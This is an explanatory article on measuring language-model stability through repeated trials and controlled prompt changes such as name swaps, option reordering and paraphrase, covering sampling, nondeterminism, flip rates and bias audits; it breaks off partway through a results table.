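# Testing the stability of language models with repeated trials and controlled changes to the prompt

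## What is a stability test, and what counts as a failure?

A stability test asks a language model the same question many times, first word for word and then with small controlled changes, and records how often the answer changes. A language model is a program that continues text, and it answers a question one fragment at a time. Researchers usually judge these models by accuracy, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right in one pass. One pass doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer if the question were repeated, if a candidate in it had a different surname, or if the answer options were in a different order.

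### One answer is one draw

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Suppose a model gives a verdict on a job applicant, and the probabilities at that point are 0.6 for "interview", 0.3 for "reserve" and 0.1 for "reject". If ten people each send the same prompt once, each sees only one verdict, and about six should see "interview", three "reserve" and one "reject".

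The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At temperature $T$ the software replaces each probability $p_i$ by

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T = 0.5$ the three probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at $T = 2$ about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Most answers contain many tokens, and one different token early on can change the rest, so the whole answer is also a random draw.

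Greedy decoding mostly hides the distribution of answers. A model that gives "interview" a probability of 0.51 produces the same greedy answer as one that gives it 0.99. Temperature zero also does not guarantee identical output, because some models may still choose at random between tokens with equal scores (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*). Some models do not offer the setting. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) bases its main results on a single greedy answer per question. A check with five random draws at temperature 1, on up to 300 questions per dataset, gave central values that differed from the greedy results. The spread between runs was small, with a standard deviation of mostly two percentage points or less, and the four methods compared kept the same order to within that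 spread.

### The parts of a test

Suppose an employer pastes in the CV of Thomas Berger, who has applied for a job as an accounts assistant, and tells the model to choose A (invite to interview), B (keep on a reserve list) or C (reject). The CV and the question together are one *item*. Each independent call to the model is a *trial*, or run. A *perturbation* is a controlled change to the prompt, and each resulting version of the item is a *variant*. A *scorer* turns each output into a recorded answer, in this case using a few lines of code that find the letter in the reply. The tester also needs to state what should stay the same, preferably in writing before the first call.

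| Version of the item | What changes | "Invite" in 20 trials (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 16 |
| Unchanged repeat | nothing | 14 |
| New layout | the same words, set out as a table | 15 |
| New name | Thomas Berger becomes Amina Yusuf | 11 |
| Options reversed | "reject" comes first, "invite" last | 6 |

The unchanged repeat produced two fewer invitations. This difference is *repeat noise*, and it is the baseline for judging the other results. The new layout is a *benign perturbation*, one meant to keep the meaning, and its result is well within the noise. The new name is a *targeted perturbation*, because the applicant's apparent sex and origin are the factor under study. The difference of five invitations looks suspicious, but with 20 trials on each side it could still be due to chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the drop of ten invitations when the options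 were reversed; the model seems to favour options near the top. Reversing the options also makes letter A mean "reject", so code that compares letters would record a change every time the model chose to invite in both versions.

When a test covers many items instead of one applicant, the usual summary is the *flip rate*, the share of items whose answer differs between two versions of the prompt or between two identical calls. Suppose the employer runs 200 CVs once under each name and 50 verdicts differ, which is a flip rate of 25%. If 44 verdicts also differ between two identical calls, the name accounts for at most three percentage points of that rate, and perhaps none. In a real test, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) varied the instructions of a language model that serves as judge for Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models' answers. When the instructions framed the judge's task as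 coding assistance, verdicts differed between identical runs about four fifths as often as they differed between versions of the instructions.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applies this plan to 100 grade-school arithmetic problems, changing them in seven ways and defining the expected behaviour for each. The answer should stay the same after paraphrase, typing errors, formatting changes, irrelevant sentences, padding or conflicting instructions. The seventh type of change makes the problem unanswerable, and the model should refuse or flag it. A language model wrote the variants, and automatic checks tested whether they kept the numbers and the meaning. Of 5,673 candidates, 1,200 failed, about a fifth. Without the checks, errors in these variants could have been mistaken for faults in the model under test.

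### Where the method comes from

Software engineers faced the underlying problem long before language models. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is right, and many programs have none. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking relations between outputs instead. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. It is hard to verify that a path is the shortest in a large network. But if the links run both ways, the distance from $x$ to $y$ must equal the distance from $y$ to $x$, so the tester can run the program in both directions, and unequal distances reveal a bug. The two paths may differ as long as their distances match. Similarly, a test of a language model should allow two replies to differ in wording if they give the same verdict.

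*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives an even smaller example, in which negating a number must leave its square unchanged. In general, a metamorphic relation has the form $R_i \Rightarrow R_o$, which means that whenever the inputs satisfy $R_i$, the outputs must satisfy $R_o$. Once someone has thought of a relation, they can apply it to any number of inputs without labelled answers.

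Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built this idea into CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language systems. CheckList's *invariance tests* change something that should not matter and check that the prediction stays the same. When the researchers swapped place names in tweets to airlines, Google's commercial sentiment model failed in 20.8% of cases. CheckList's *directional expectation tests* make a change that should push the output one way, or at least not the other. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame." should not make a tweet more positive, but the same model's sentiment score rose by more than the permitted margin in 34.6% of cases.

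Cho and colleagues later applied the approach to three large language models (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2), using 36 relations and about 561,000 groups of related inputs. On average, 18% of the groups violated their relation, with rates ranging from nearly zero for some relations to 80% for one.

### Steady, right, and steady on average

A model can pass such a test and still answer incorrectly. In about 27% of Cho and colleagues' groups, the relation held even though the model's answer to the original input was wrong by the dataset's label. That figure is probably somewhat inflated, because one of the four tasks (naming the relation between two entities) often has several acceptable answers and the dataset lists only one. On sentiment analysis, the share was still 13%. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) covers 5,116 pairings of a model with a question, each run 20 times. The answer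 was identical on every run in 91.3% of the pairings and correct on every run in 86.0%, so in at least 5.3% the model gave the same wrong answer all 20 times.

An average score can also stay nearly the same while individual answers change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, running the Arena-Hard judge twice with the same setup shifted the overall score by about one point but changed a fifth of the individual verdicts. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8's success rates on a set of 500 programming tasks stayed within a point over four repetitions, while results on individual tasks varied. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing typically changed average accuracy by no more than five points because newly wrong and newly correct answers offset each other.

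How much individual answers vary between runs depends heavily on the task. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered 200 questions four times each with the help of a scientific simulator. It got 42 right every time, 40 wrong every time, and the other 118 right on some runs and wrong on others. This is consistent with the 91.3% of identical answers above, because many benchmark questions are too easy or too hard for a given model's answers to vary. In *What the Window Does Not Contain*, only 1.9% of the pairings had a correct rate between 0.3 and 0.7.

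*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) sets out a simple way to keep both facts in view. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in the score of item $i$ between two conditions, and let $N$ be the number of items. Then

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad \mathrm{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

$L$ is the net change across items, while INS, the item instability, measures the size of the changes without letting gains and losses cancel. If a test has two items and one gains 0.20 while the other loses 0.20, $L$ is zero and INS is 0.20. In an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, the median size of $L$ over 32 comparisons was 0.0068 and the median INS was 0.0678, about ten times as large. Some of that INS may be noise, because random differences between runs of the same prompt also add to it. INS therefore needs to be compared with its value on repeats of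 the unchanged prompt, as a flip rate does.

Changes in individual results that the average does not show may be random scatter or a systematic shift, and a flip rate mixes the two. If the model in the CV example invites Thomas Berger with probability 0.8, two identical calls disagree with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. If the new name lowers the probability to 0.6, one call under each name gives different results with probability $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.44$. A 20-point drop in the applicant's chances therefore adds only 12 points to the flip rate. The direction of the flips is far more informative. In 100 such pairs, about 32 invitations disappear and 12 appear, whereas scatter alone would give about 16 each way. By this measure, the Arena-Hard repeat looks like scatter, with 56 verdicts moving towards one system and 49 towards the other.

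Cho and colleagues checked for random variation by running all 99,099 groups that had violated their relation nine more times. Only 28% failed on all ten runs, though 62% failed on six or more. They conclude that randomness is no major concern, which seems a little generous, because more than a third of the groups failed on half the runs or fewer. They also did not re-run the groups that had passed, so the number that passed by luck is unknown.

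*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's error in a similar way, into squared bias, which comes from leaning consistently towards a wrong answer, and variance, which comes from inconsistency. It calls variance as a fraction of total error *error-incoherence*, which is 0 when the model errs the same way every time and 1 when all its error comes from inconsistency. The paper estimates this fraction from at least 30 samples per question. Measuring bias in this sense requires a known right answer, whereas the CV test can detect a shift in the model's answers between two names without anyone knowing whether the applicant deserved an interview.

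### When the answer ought to change

A change to the prompt tests stability only if the right answer should stay the same, and that has to be justified for each change. For example, presenting a CV as a table instead of paragraphs is irrelevant if the applicant wants an accounts job, but the layout is evidence of skill if the job is typesetting. Reversing the order of the options doesn't affect the right answer unless the prompt tells the model to choose the first option that applies, in which case the right answer may change.

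The same edit can leave the correct answer unchanged in one task and change it in another. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives synonym replacement as a reasonable relation for sentiment analysis, since the label should not change. Cho and colleagues point out that replacing "great" with "superb" may properly raise a sentiment *score*, while replacing "tallest building" with "highest building" in a question should not change the answer. Other edits damage the text too much to be a fair test. One of their automatic misspellings turned "capital" into "apitpul", and a model's failure to name the capital of Chile after that edit is weak evidence of instability. Cho and colleagues inspected more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that had changed the text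 too much or too little, so a raw failure rate from an unchecked test is likely to be much too high.

Failures are harder to define when the instructions change, because the definition depends on what the prompt asked for. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Some prompts stressed one of these relations. With the prompt that stressed contradiction, Qwen3-4B found 97.0% of the contradictions, up from 80.7% under a neutral prompt, but its accuracy on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first fell from 87.4% to 77.8%. Overall accuracy barely changed. This shift is predictable, so it isn't noise. It is a failure for a user who wants the correct label, because the sentences had not changed, but not for one who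 wants contradictions flagged.

Sometimes a model fails because its answer does *not* change. In Golsefid's seventh family, where the model should decline to answer, the three models reached through commercial services flagged only 7% to 8% of the problems with an impossible premise. For the rest, they mostly did the arithmetic and returned a number.

### What the tests are for

One use of a stability test is to estimate the uncertainty in a score. Anyone ranking two systems cares about the average, so verdicts that flip in both directions and cancel out do little harm. The ranking needs a margin of error that covers the choice of questions and wordings as well as random variation between repeated trials (statisticians call these parts variance components). A steady average is little reassurance to someone who acts on single answers, as the employer does.

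The other use is to find the point at which a model's behaviour stops being reliable. Golsefid defines a *Collapse Point* as the mildest level of a perturbation at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's baseline. When irrelevant text was added, GPT-4o-mini reached this point at the first level and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. All four models tested reached it under conflicting instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency under identical conditions and robustness under changed ones as separate parts of reliability, and warns that a more capable system is not automatically more reliable. Consistent results also help with diagnosis. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each model five times, found little variation, and could therefore treat recurring mistakes, such as misreading restrictive wording, as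 real weaknesses of the models.

Hägele and colleagues think the distinction between bias and variance matters for safety. A system whose failures come mostly from bias behaves as if it were pursuing the wrong goal, which is the danger that much alignment research focuses on. Failures that come mostly from variance would look more like industrial accidents.

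## How often does a model disagree with itself when the prompt stays the same?

A change to the prompt explains a new answer only if the answer would otherwise have stayed the same. *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026), which has language models write reviews of documents, tested a fix for hallucinations, which are claims that a model makes up. On one document, Claude Opus 4.7 produced 20 hallucinations without the fix and 13 with it. When the researchers ran both versions again, it produced 9 without the fix and 14 with it, so the first run suggested that the fix helps and the second that it does harm. Over five runs of each version, the reviews written with the fix averaged 1.8 fewer hallucinations, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 fewer to 3.3 more, so the fix may have no effect.

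Any perturbation test therefore needs unchanged repeats as its first control. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero with and without changes to the prompt. The number of distinct texts was 24% of the number of runs when the prompt stayed the same and 57% when it varied. A tester who ran only the varied prompts would attribute the whole 57% to the changes. At temperature 0.7, the unchanged prompt already gave a new text on 99% of runs, so the count of distinct texts had almost no room to rise and could hardly show any effect of a perturbation.

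### The flip rate to expect from chance

Suppose a model answers an item "yes" with probability $p$ and "no" otherwise, and that separate calls are independent. Two identical calls can disagree in two ways. The first may give "yes" and the second "no", with probability $p(1-p)$, or the reverse may happen, with probability $(1-p)p$. The expected flip rate is the sum:

$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2p(1-p).$$

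At $p = 0.8$ this gives the 32% already worked out for Thomas Berger's CV. The rate peaks at 50% when $p = 0.5$ and falls to 18% at $p = 0.9$ and 2% at $p = 0.99$. With more than two possible answers the formula becomes $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. The hiring model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for its three verdicts would disagree with itself 54% of the time.

Over many items, the expected flip rate is the average of $2p(1-p)$ across the items, and the overall share of "yes" answers does not determine it. A model that always says "yes" to half the items and always "no" to the other half never flips. One that tosses a coin on every item has the same share of "yes" answers and flips on half of them. The tester has to measure the noise item by item. If $x$ of $n$ trials on an item give "yes", the share of pairs of trials that disagree is

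$$\frac{2x(n-x)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The 16 invitations in 20 trials for Thomas Berger give $128/380$, or about 34%.

### Why temperature zero does not stop the variation

Under greedy decoding, $p$ should in theory be 0 or 1, so repeated runs should always give the same answer. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested this systematically in an early paper, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o answered 99.6% of the questions in a navigation task the same way on all ten runs, but only half of those in college mathematics. Longer outputs tended to be less stable.

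The variation may come from how commercial services run the models. When the researchers ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own graphics processors (GPUs), without the optimisations that these services use for speed, it behaved deterministically.

The variation begins with rounding. A computer stores numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1000 + 4 + 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Language models perform enormous numbers of such additions, often in a 16-bit format called BF16, which stores 1.00012 as 1.

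A tiny rounding difference can change which token a model chooses when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two greedy answers to the same question at the first token where they differ. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding chose "know". In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have".

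Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions between identical calls to the parallel threads of a GPU, which may finish in a different order each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, quotes that explanation and disputes it. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time. The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. Other users' traffic therefore alters the rounding in a user's answer. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same set of requests would produce the same outputs, but no single user can see or repeat that set.

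He tested this by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He then replaced the GPU routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. The deterministic software was slower in a separate trial with a smaller model, where 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

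A different machine can have the same effect as a different batch. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always with greedy decoding. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. In a 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. The BF16 figure is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about one point.

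### What the user cannot control

Users of commercial services have little control over any of this, and some newer models do not let them set the temperature. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-series reasoning models do not support the setting. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected it in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study that used language models to find personal information in medical notes. A pipeline using that model had a standard deviation of 0.018 in its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) over five trials, compared with 0.002 for a Claude Sonnet 4.6 set-up at temperature zero. The missing setting is probably not the only reason for the larger variation, because the Opus pipeline had several steps and the Sonnet set-up used a single pass.

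Even where a model allows temperature zero, it's risky to assume that repeats are unnecessary. *Answering the persona, not the person* repeated its questions three times for GPT-5-mini but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the researchers expected near-identical answers at temperature zero. That may be reasonable for one-line survey answers, but it is doubtful for long outputs. In *Transcribe, Then Reason*, two of three repeats of a Gemini review at temperature zero matched exactly, while the third differed by about 100 words in length and by six in its count of hallucinations.

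Some apparent instability comes from outside the model. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran four models 100 times each on a simulated break-in. Of the 1,135 calls to Claude, 91 failed because Anthropic's servers were overloaded, and the paper attributes most of Claude's variation between runs to those failures. The researchers also found that their code had left Claude at its default temperature of 1.0 instead of the 0.3 they intended for all four models. Repeated trials pick up variation from the whole test setup, so a tester needs to log errors and settings before attributing that variation to the model. A provider may also change a model over time, which repeats from one afternoon cannot reveal.

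### What each measure hides

Researchers summarise repeated runs in several ways, and the choice of summary can change the conclusion. The table shows an example in which the right answer is "yes" and the model gives it with probability 0.8 on each of ten runs.

| Measure | Definition | Value | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across all runs | chance that every run gives the same answer | 11% | whether one run differed or half of them did |
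| Majority share | share of runs that give the most common answer | 80% | how the remaining runs divide |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ | 0.72 bits | which answers the model confuses |
| pass@10 | chance of at least one right answer | over 99.99% | how often the model fails |
| pass^10 | chance that all ten answers are right | 11% | whether the model fails once or always |

The first three measures also ignore whether the answers are right.

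How often runs agree depends on whether the raw text has to match or only the answer a scorer extracts from it. Atil and colleagues measured both. On a task about the order of three objects, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions, but the same raw text for only 36.8%. Similarly, in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of the code per experiment at temperature zero, and every version was correct. Such differences rarely matter to a human reader, but they can break software that expects a fixed format.

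The figure also falls as the number of runs grows. The item in the table has a 68% chance of agreement over two runs and an 11% chance over ten, so results from different numbers of runs are not comparable. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) use a softer rule in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, where an answer counts as consistent if it appears in at least nine of ten runs. They repeated two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) and MedQA (questions from the US medical licensing exam), ten times at each of three temperatures. Most small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, answered between 50% and 85% of questions consistently at their best temperature. Three medium-sized models reached 96% to 99% on MMLU-Redux.

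A model's average accuracy can be stable while its individual answers vary. At temperature 0.3, the small model Llama-3-8B scored 59.0% on MMLU-Redux, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points between runs, yet it answered just 53% of the questions consistently. That share is probably slightly too high. A question that the model answers the same way 80% of the time has a 38% chance of passing the nine-in-ten rule, and one that it answers the same way 90% of the time has a 74% chance.

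The two studies report very different consistency for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. Pinhanez and colleagues found that it answered 99% of questions consistently at temperature 0.3. Atil and colleagues, at temperature zero, found full agreement on only 7% of the college mathematics questions and at most 85% on any task with examples in the prompt. The studies covered different subjects and used different serving software, and Atil and colleagues required all ten runs to agree, while Pinhanez and colleagues required only nine. The form of the answer probably matters too. Pinhanez and colleagues asked for the letter of the right option, which leaves fewer tokens where two runs can differ. A consistency figure therefore describes a model on a particular task, with a particular prompt and server.

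A flip rate based on majority share is easy to misread as the rate at which two runs disagree. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two responses to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task at temperature 1. He defines the flip rate as one minus the majority share and finds an average of 13.6%. Two randomly chosen runs disagree more often, because either may depart from the majority. His average corresponds to disagreement in between about 14% and 24% of pairs, depending on how the instability is spread over the tasks. It was spread very unevenly. The median task had a flip rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while eight of the 29 tasks exceeded 20% for each judge.

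These figures also reflect more than random variation between repeats, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two responses between trials. A judge that always preferred the first response would therefore appear to flip. At temperature zero, the rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Entropy also shows how the minority answers are distributed. If 60% of runs agree and the other 40% all choose one alternative, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If that 40% splits equally between two alternatives, the entropy is 1.37 bits. But entropy doesn't measure how much the difference between answers matters to the applicant, so an even split between "interview" and "reserve" has the same entropy as one between "interview" and "reject".

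### One success or no failures

The measures pass@k and pass^k take the right answer into account. If a model answers an item correctly with probability $p$ and the $k$ attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

Suppose two models each score 60% in a single run. Model A has a 60% chance of success on every item, while model B always succeeds on 60% of the items and always fails on the rest. With five attempts, A's pass@5 (at least one success) is $1 - 0.4^5$, or 99%, and its pass^5 (success every time) is $0.6^5$, or 8%, while both figures are 60% for B. A programmer who can test five candidate solutions and keep one that works would therefore choose A, while an employer who acts on every answer would choose B. In Atil and colleagues' data, GPT-4o shows a similar gap across ten runs on college mathematics, getting 88% of the questions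 right at least once and 44% right every time.

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) set several thresholds between these extremes. They put 198 PhD-level science questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, 100 times under each of four prompts. A model passed a question if it answered correctly in at least 51 runs, at least 90 or all 100, depending on the threshold. With the standard prompt, the share of questions GPT-4o passed exceeded the 25% expected from guessing by 22 percentage points at the lowest threshold, 11 at the middle one and 5 at the highest. GPT-4o was therefore right in most runs but not all on roughly one question in six.

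The 5-point gap was not statistically significant, and Meincke and colleagues conclude that neither model clearly beat random guessing at the higher thresholds. That comparison overstates how well guessing would do. Someone who guesses at random among four options on each run is right 25% of the time on average, but would almost never get a question right on at least 51 of 100 runs, let alone all 100. The same guesser would pass almost every question under pass@100.

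### How much of a score is noise?

When a model gives a score instead of a choice, the variance between runs measures how much it disagrees with itself. Yagubyan also had each judge score every response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Of the total variance, 55.3% lay between questions and 44.7% within them. He treats the first part as real differences in quality and the second as noise. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The average gap between the two competing responses was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so a single score of 9 against 8 is weak evidence that one response is better.

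The 44.7% does not apply to other tests, however, because Yagubyan chose responses of similar high quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4, which keeps the variance between questions small. If that variance were four times as large and the noise unchanged, the share within questions would fall to about 17%. The 44.7% also combines two judges. Noise made up about 42% of the variance for GPT-4o-mini alone and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini alone. Both shares are below 44.7%, so the combined figure may count some steady disagreement between the judges as noise. The variance between questions can reflect bias as well as true quality, since a judge that consistently overrates long answers adds to it.

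If the scorer is also a language model, its noise adds to that of the model under test. In *Transcribe, Then Reason*, GPT-5.4 counted the hallucinations in the same review several times. Its counts differed by at most one for a review with few hallucinations, but by as much as 17 for a review with many. Running the scorer again on stored outputs separates its noise from that of the model under test.

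### Stable answers that are still wrong

Repeating a single prompt measures how much a model's answers vary under that wording, not how much they would change under another. Meincke and colleagues compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question", using 100 runs of each. GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 in the opposite direction on another, although the difference over all 198 questions was negligible.

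Perfect stability doesn't rule out error either. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on gene activity in lung cancer patients and asked them to pick the 20 most promising genes from 127 borderline cases. Each model returned the same genes on all ten runs at temperature zero. Riasat measured the overlap between two lists as the number of genes in both divided by the number in either. The overlap with her statistical reference was 0.14 for GPT-5.2, 1.00 for Gemini and 0.00 for Claude. The overlap between each model's lists for two wordings of the request was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini and 1.00 for Claude.

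The ranking results reflect less badly on the models than they appear to. The models had to weigh both the size of each gene's effect and its statistical significance, but the reference ranks by significance alone, so a model could follow the prompt and still differ from the reference. Under the second wording, the models had to rank mainly by effect size, which is a different task, so a changed list may have been the right response.

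A simpler task in the same study gives better evidence. Riasat asked the models to list every gene with an adjusted p-value above 0.05 and no higher than 0.10. Anyone could find these genes with a spreadsheet filter, and the table contained 35 of them. The models typically gave the same answer on every run, but the overlap with the correct list was 0.47 for GPT-5.2, 0.28 for Gemini and zero for Claude. In another ranking task, Claude listed an average of 20 genes per run that were not in the table.

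## What happens when only a name is changed?

Changing only a name can test whether a model reasons consistently or whether it favors some groups of people over others. Suppose Sophie has 31 building blocks in an arithmetic problem, and the tester renames her Priya. The total stays the same, so a new answer suggests that the model's calculation depends on irrelevant details. The verdict on a job application should also stay the same when Thomas Berger becomes Amina Yusuf. But the new name carries information about sex and origin, so a changed verdict may mean that the model treats people differently on those grounds. In the arithmetic problem, a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right is a fault, but with job applications the tester mainly wants to know whether one group gets worse verdicts more often than the other.

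### Names in arithmetic problems

The best-known test with arithmetic is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which started from GSM8K, a public set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems. These problems may have been in the models' training data, so a good score could partly reflect memorisation. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new sets of 100 questions, then tested 25 models on them. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the 50 new scores.

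The widely read paper *GSM-Symbolic* concluded that language models do not reason formally. According to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the paper claimed that scores vary noticeably when the names and values in a question change, that they fall when the numbers change, and that adding an irrelevant clause can lower them by up to 65%. The paper's main dataset changes names and numbers together, so it can't show the effect of changing only a name.

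In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova and colleagues re-analysed the published scores. They argue that chance alone would produce much of the variation. If a model answers each of $N$ questions correctly with probability $p$, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$. At 90% accuracy on 100 questions, that is 3 points, so a drop from 93 on the original questions to an average of 90 on the new ones is within the range expected from chance.

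Three points is an upper limit, because it assumes that all questions are equally hard. If question $t$ has its own probability $p_t$, with mean $\bar p$ and variance $v$ across questions, the variance of the number correct is

$$\sum_t p_t(1-p_t) = N\left[\bar p(1-\bar p) - v\right].$$

Suppose a model always solves 80 of the questions and solves the other 20 half the time. It still averages 90%, but the standard deviation falls to 2.2 points. The published scores fit this pattern. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored between about 69% and 81% on the 50 new sets, a range of 12 points. If every question were equally hard, the range would typically be about 20 points.

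When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, three did significantly worse on the new questions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. They then took one model from each of seven families, to avoid counting closely related models as separate evidence. The decline was barely significant for the largest models (p = 0.047) and not quite significant for the smallest (p = 0.078). The irrelevant clauses, however, made every model significantly worse.

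The tests on single models probably missed some real declines. Ivanova and colleagues had only overall scores, so they could not compare each new question with its original. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models again and made that comparison with the model

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = a + u_t + bV,$$

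where $u_t$ allows for the difficulty of template $t$, and $V$ is 1 for a new question and 0 for an original. The coefficient $b$ differed significantly from zero for 8 of the 20 models. One false alarm among 20 tests would be normal at this threshold, but eight would not. So some of these models really did respond differently to the new questions, though a claim about language models in general goes too far. All 20 are older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

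The new numbers are a more likely cause than the new names. Mirzadeh and colleagues print an example template based on a problem with 62 toys in total, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues used a separate addition test to estimate how often Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right. Their estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is not far from the 5.9 points the model lost on the new questions overall.

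One template is weak evidence about the whole set, but Długosz and colleagues found that the new questions contain larger numbers overall. When they added the size of the numbers to their statistical model, the difference between old and new questions was no longer significant for four of the eight language models. The difference also disappeared for Phi-2 when it wrote a short Python program to do the arithmetic. A test of name changes should therefore keep every number the same.

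### Names that signal a group

Audits of how models treat people follow the design of a labour-market experiment. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious CVs that differed in racially suggestive names but not in qualifications, and found substantially different callback rates. An employer would notice the same CV arriving under two names, but separate calls to a language model share no memory, so a tester can submit both versions and compare each pair of answers.

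Young and Matthews (2026) applied this design to emergency medicine in *EQUITRIAGE*. They built short case descriptions from a Boston hospital's records and asked five models, run at temperature zero, to rate each patient's urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). In 9,346 pairs, only the patient's gender and first name changed. For example, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain, became DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same pain, pulse and blood pressure. The new name always came from the same racial group as the original.

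Between 9.9% and 43.8% of the pairs flipped, depending on the model. Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because each rate exceeds the 5% they allowed for random variation. They measured that variation directly only for Gemini 3 Flash, where 2 of 499 repeated cases changed. Their data contain another baseline, a condition called Blind, in which they removed the name, age and gender. This should make the two versions of each case identical, so any flips between them would be random variation.

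| Model | Flips after swapping name and gender | Flips between Blind versions | Flips against the woman per flip against the man, after the swap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) |
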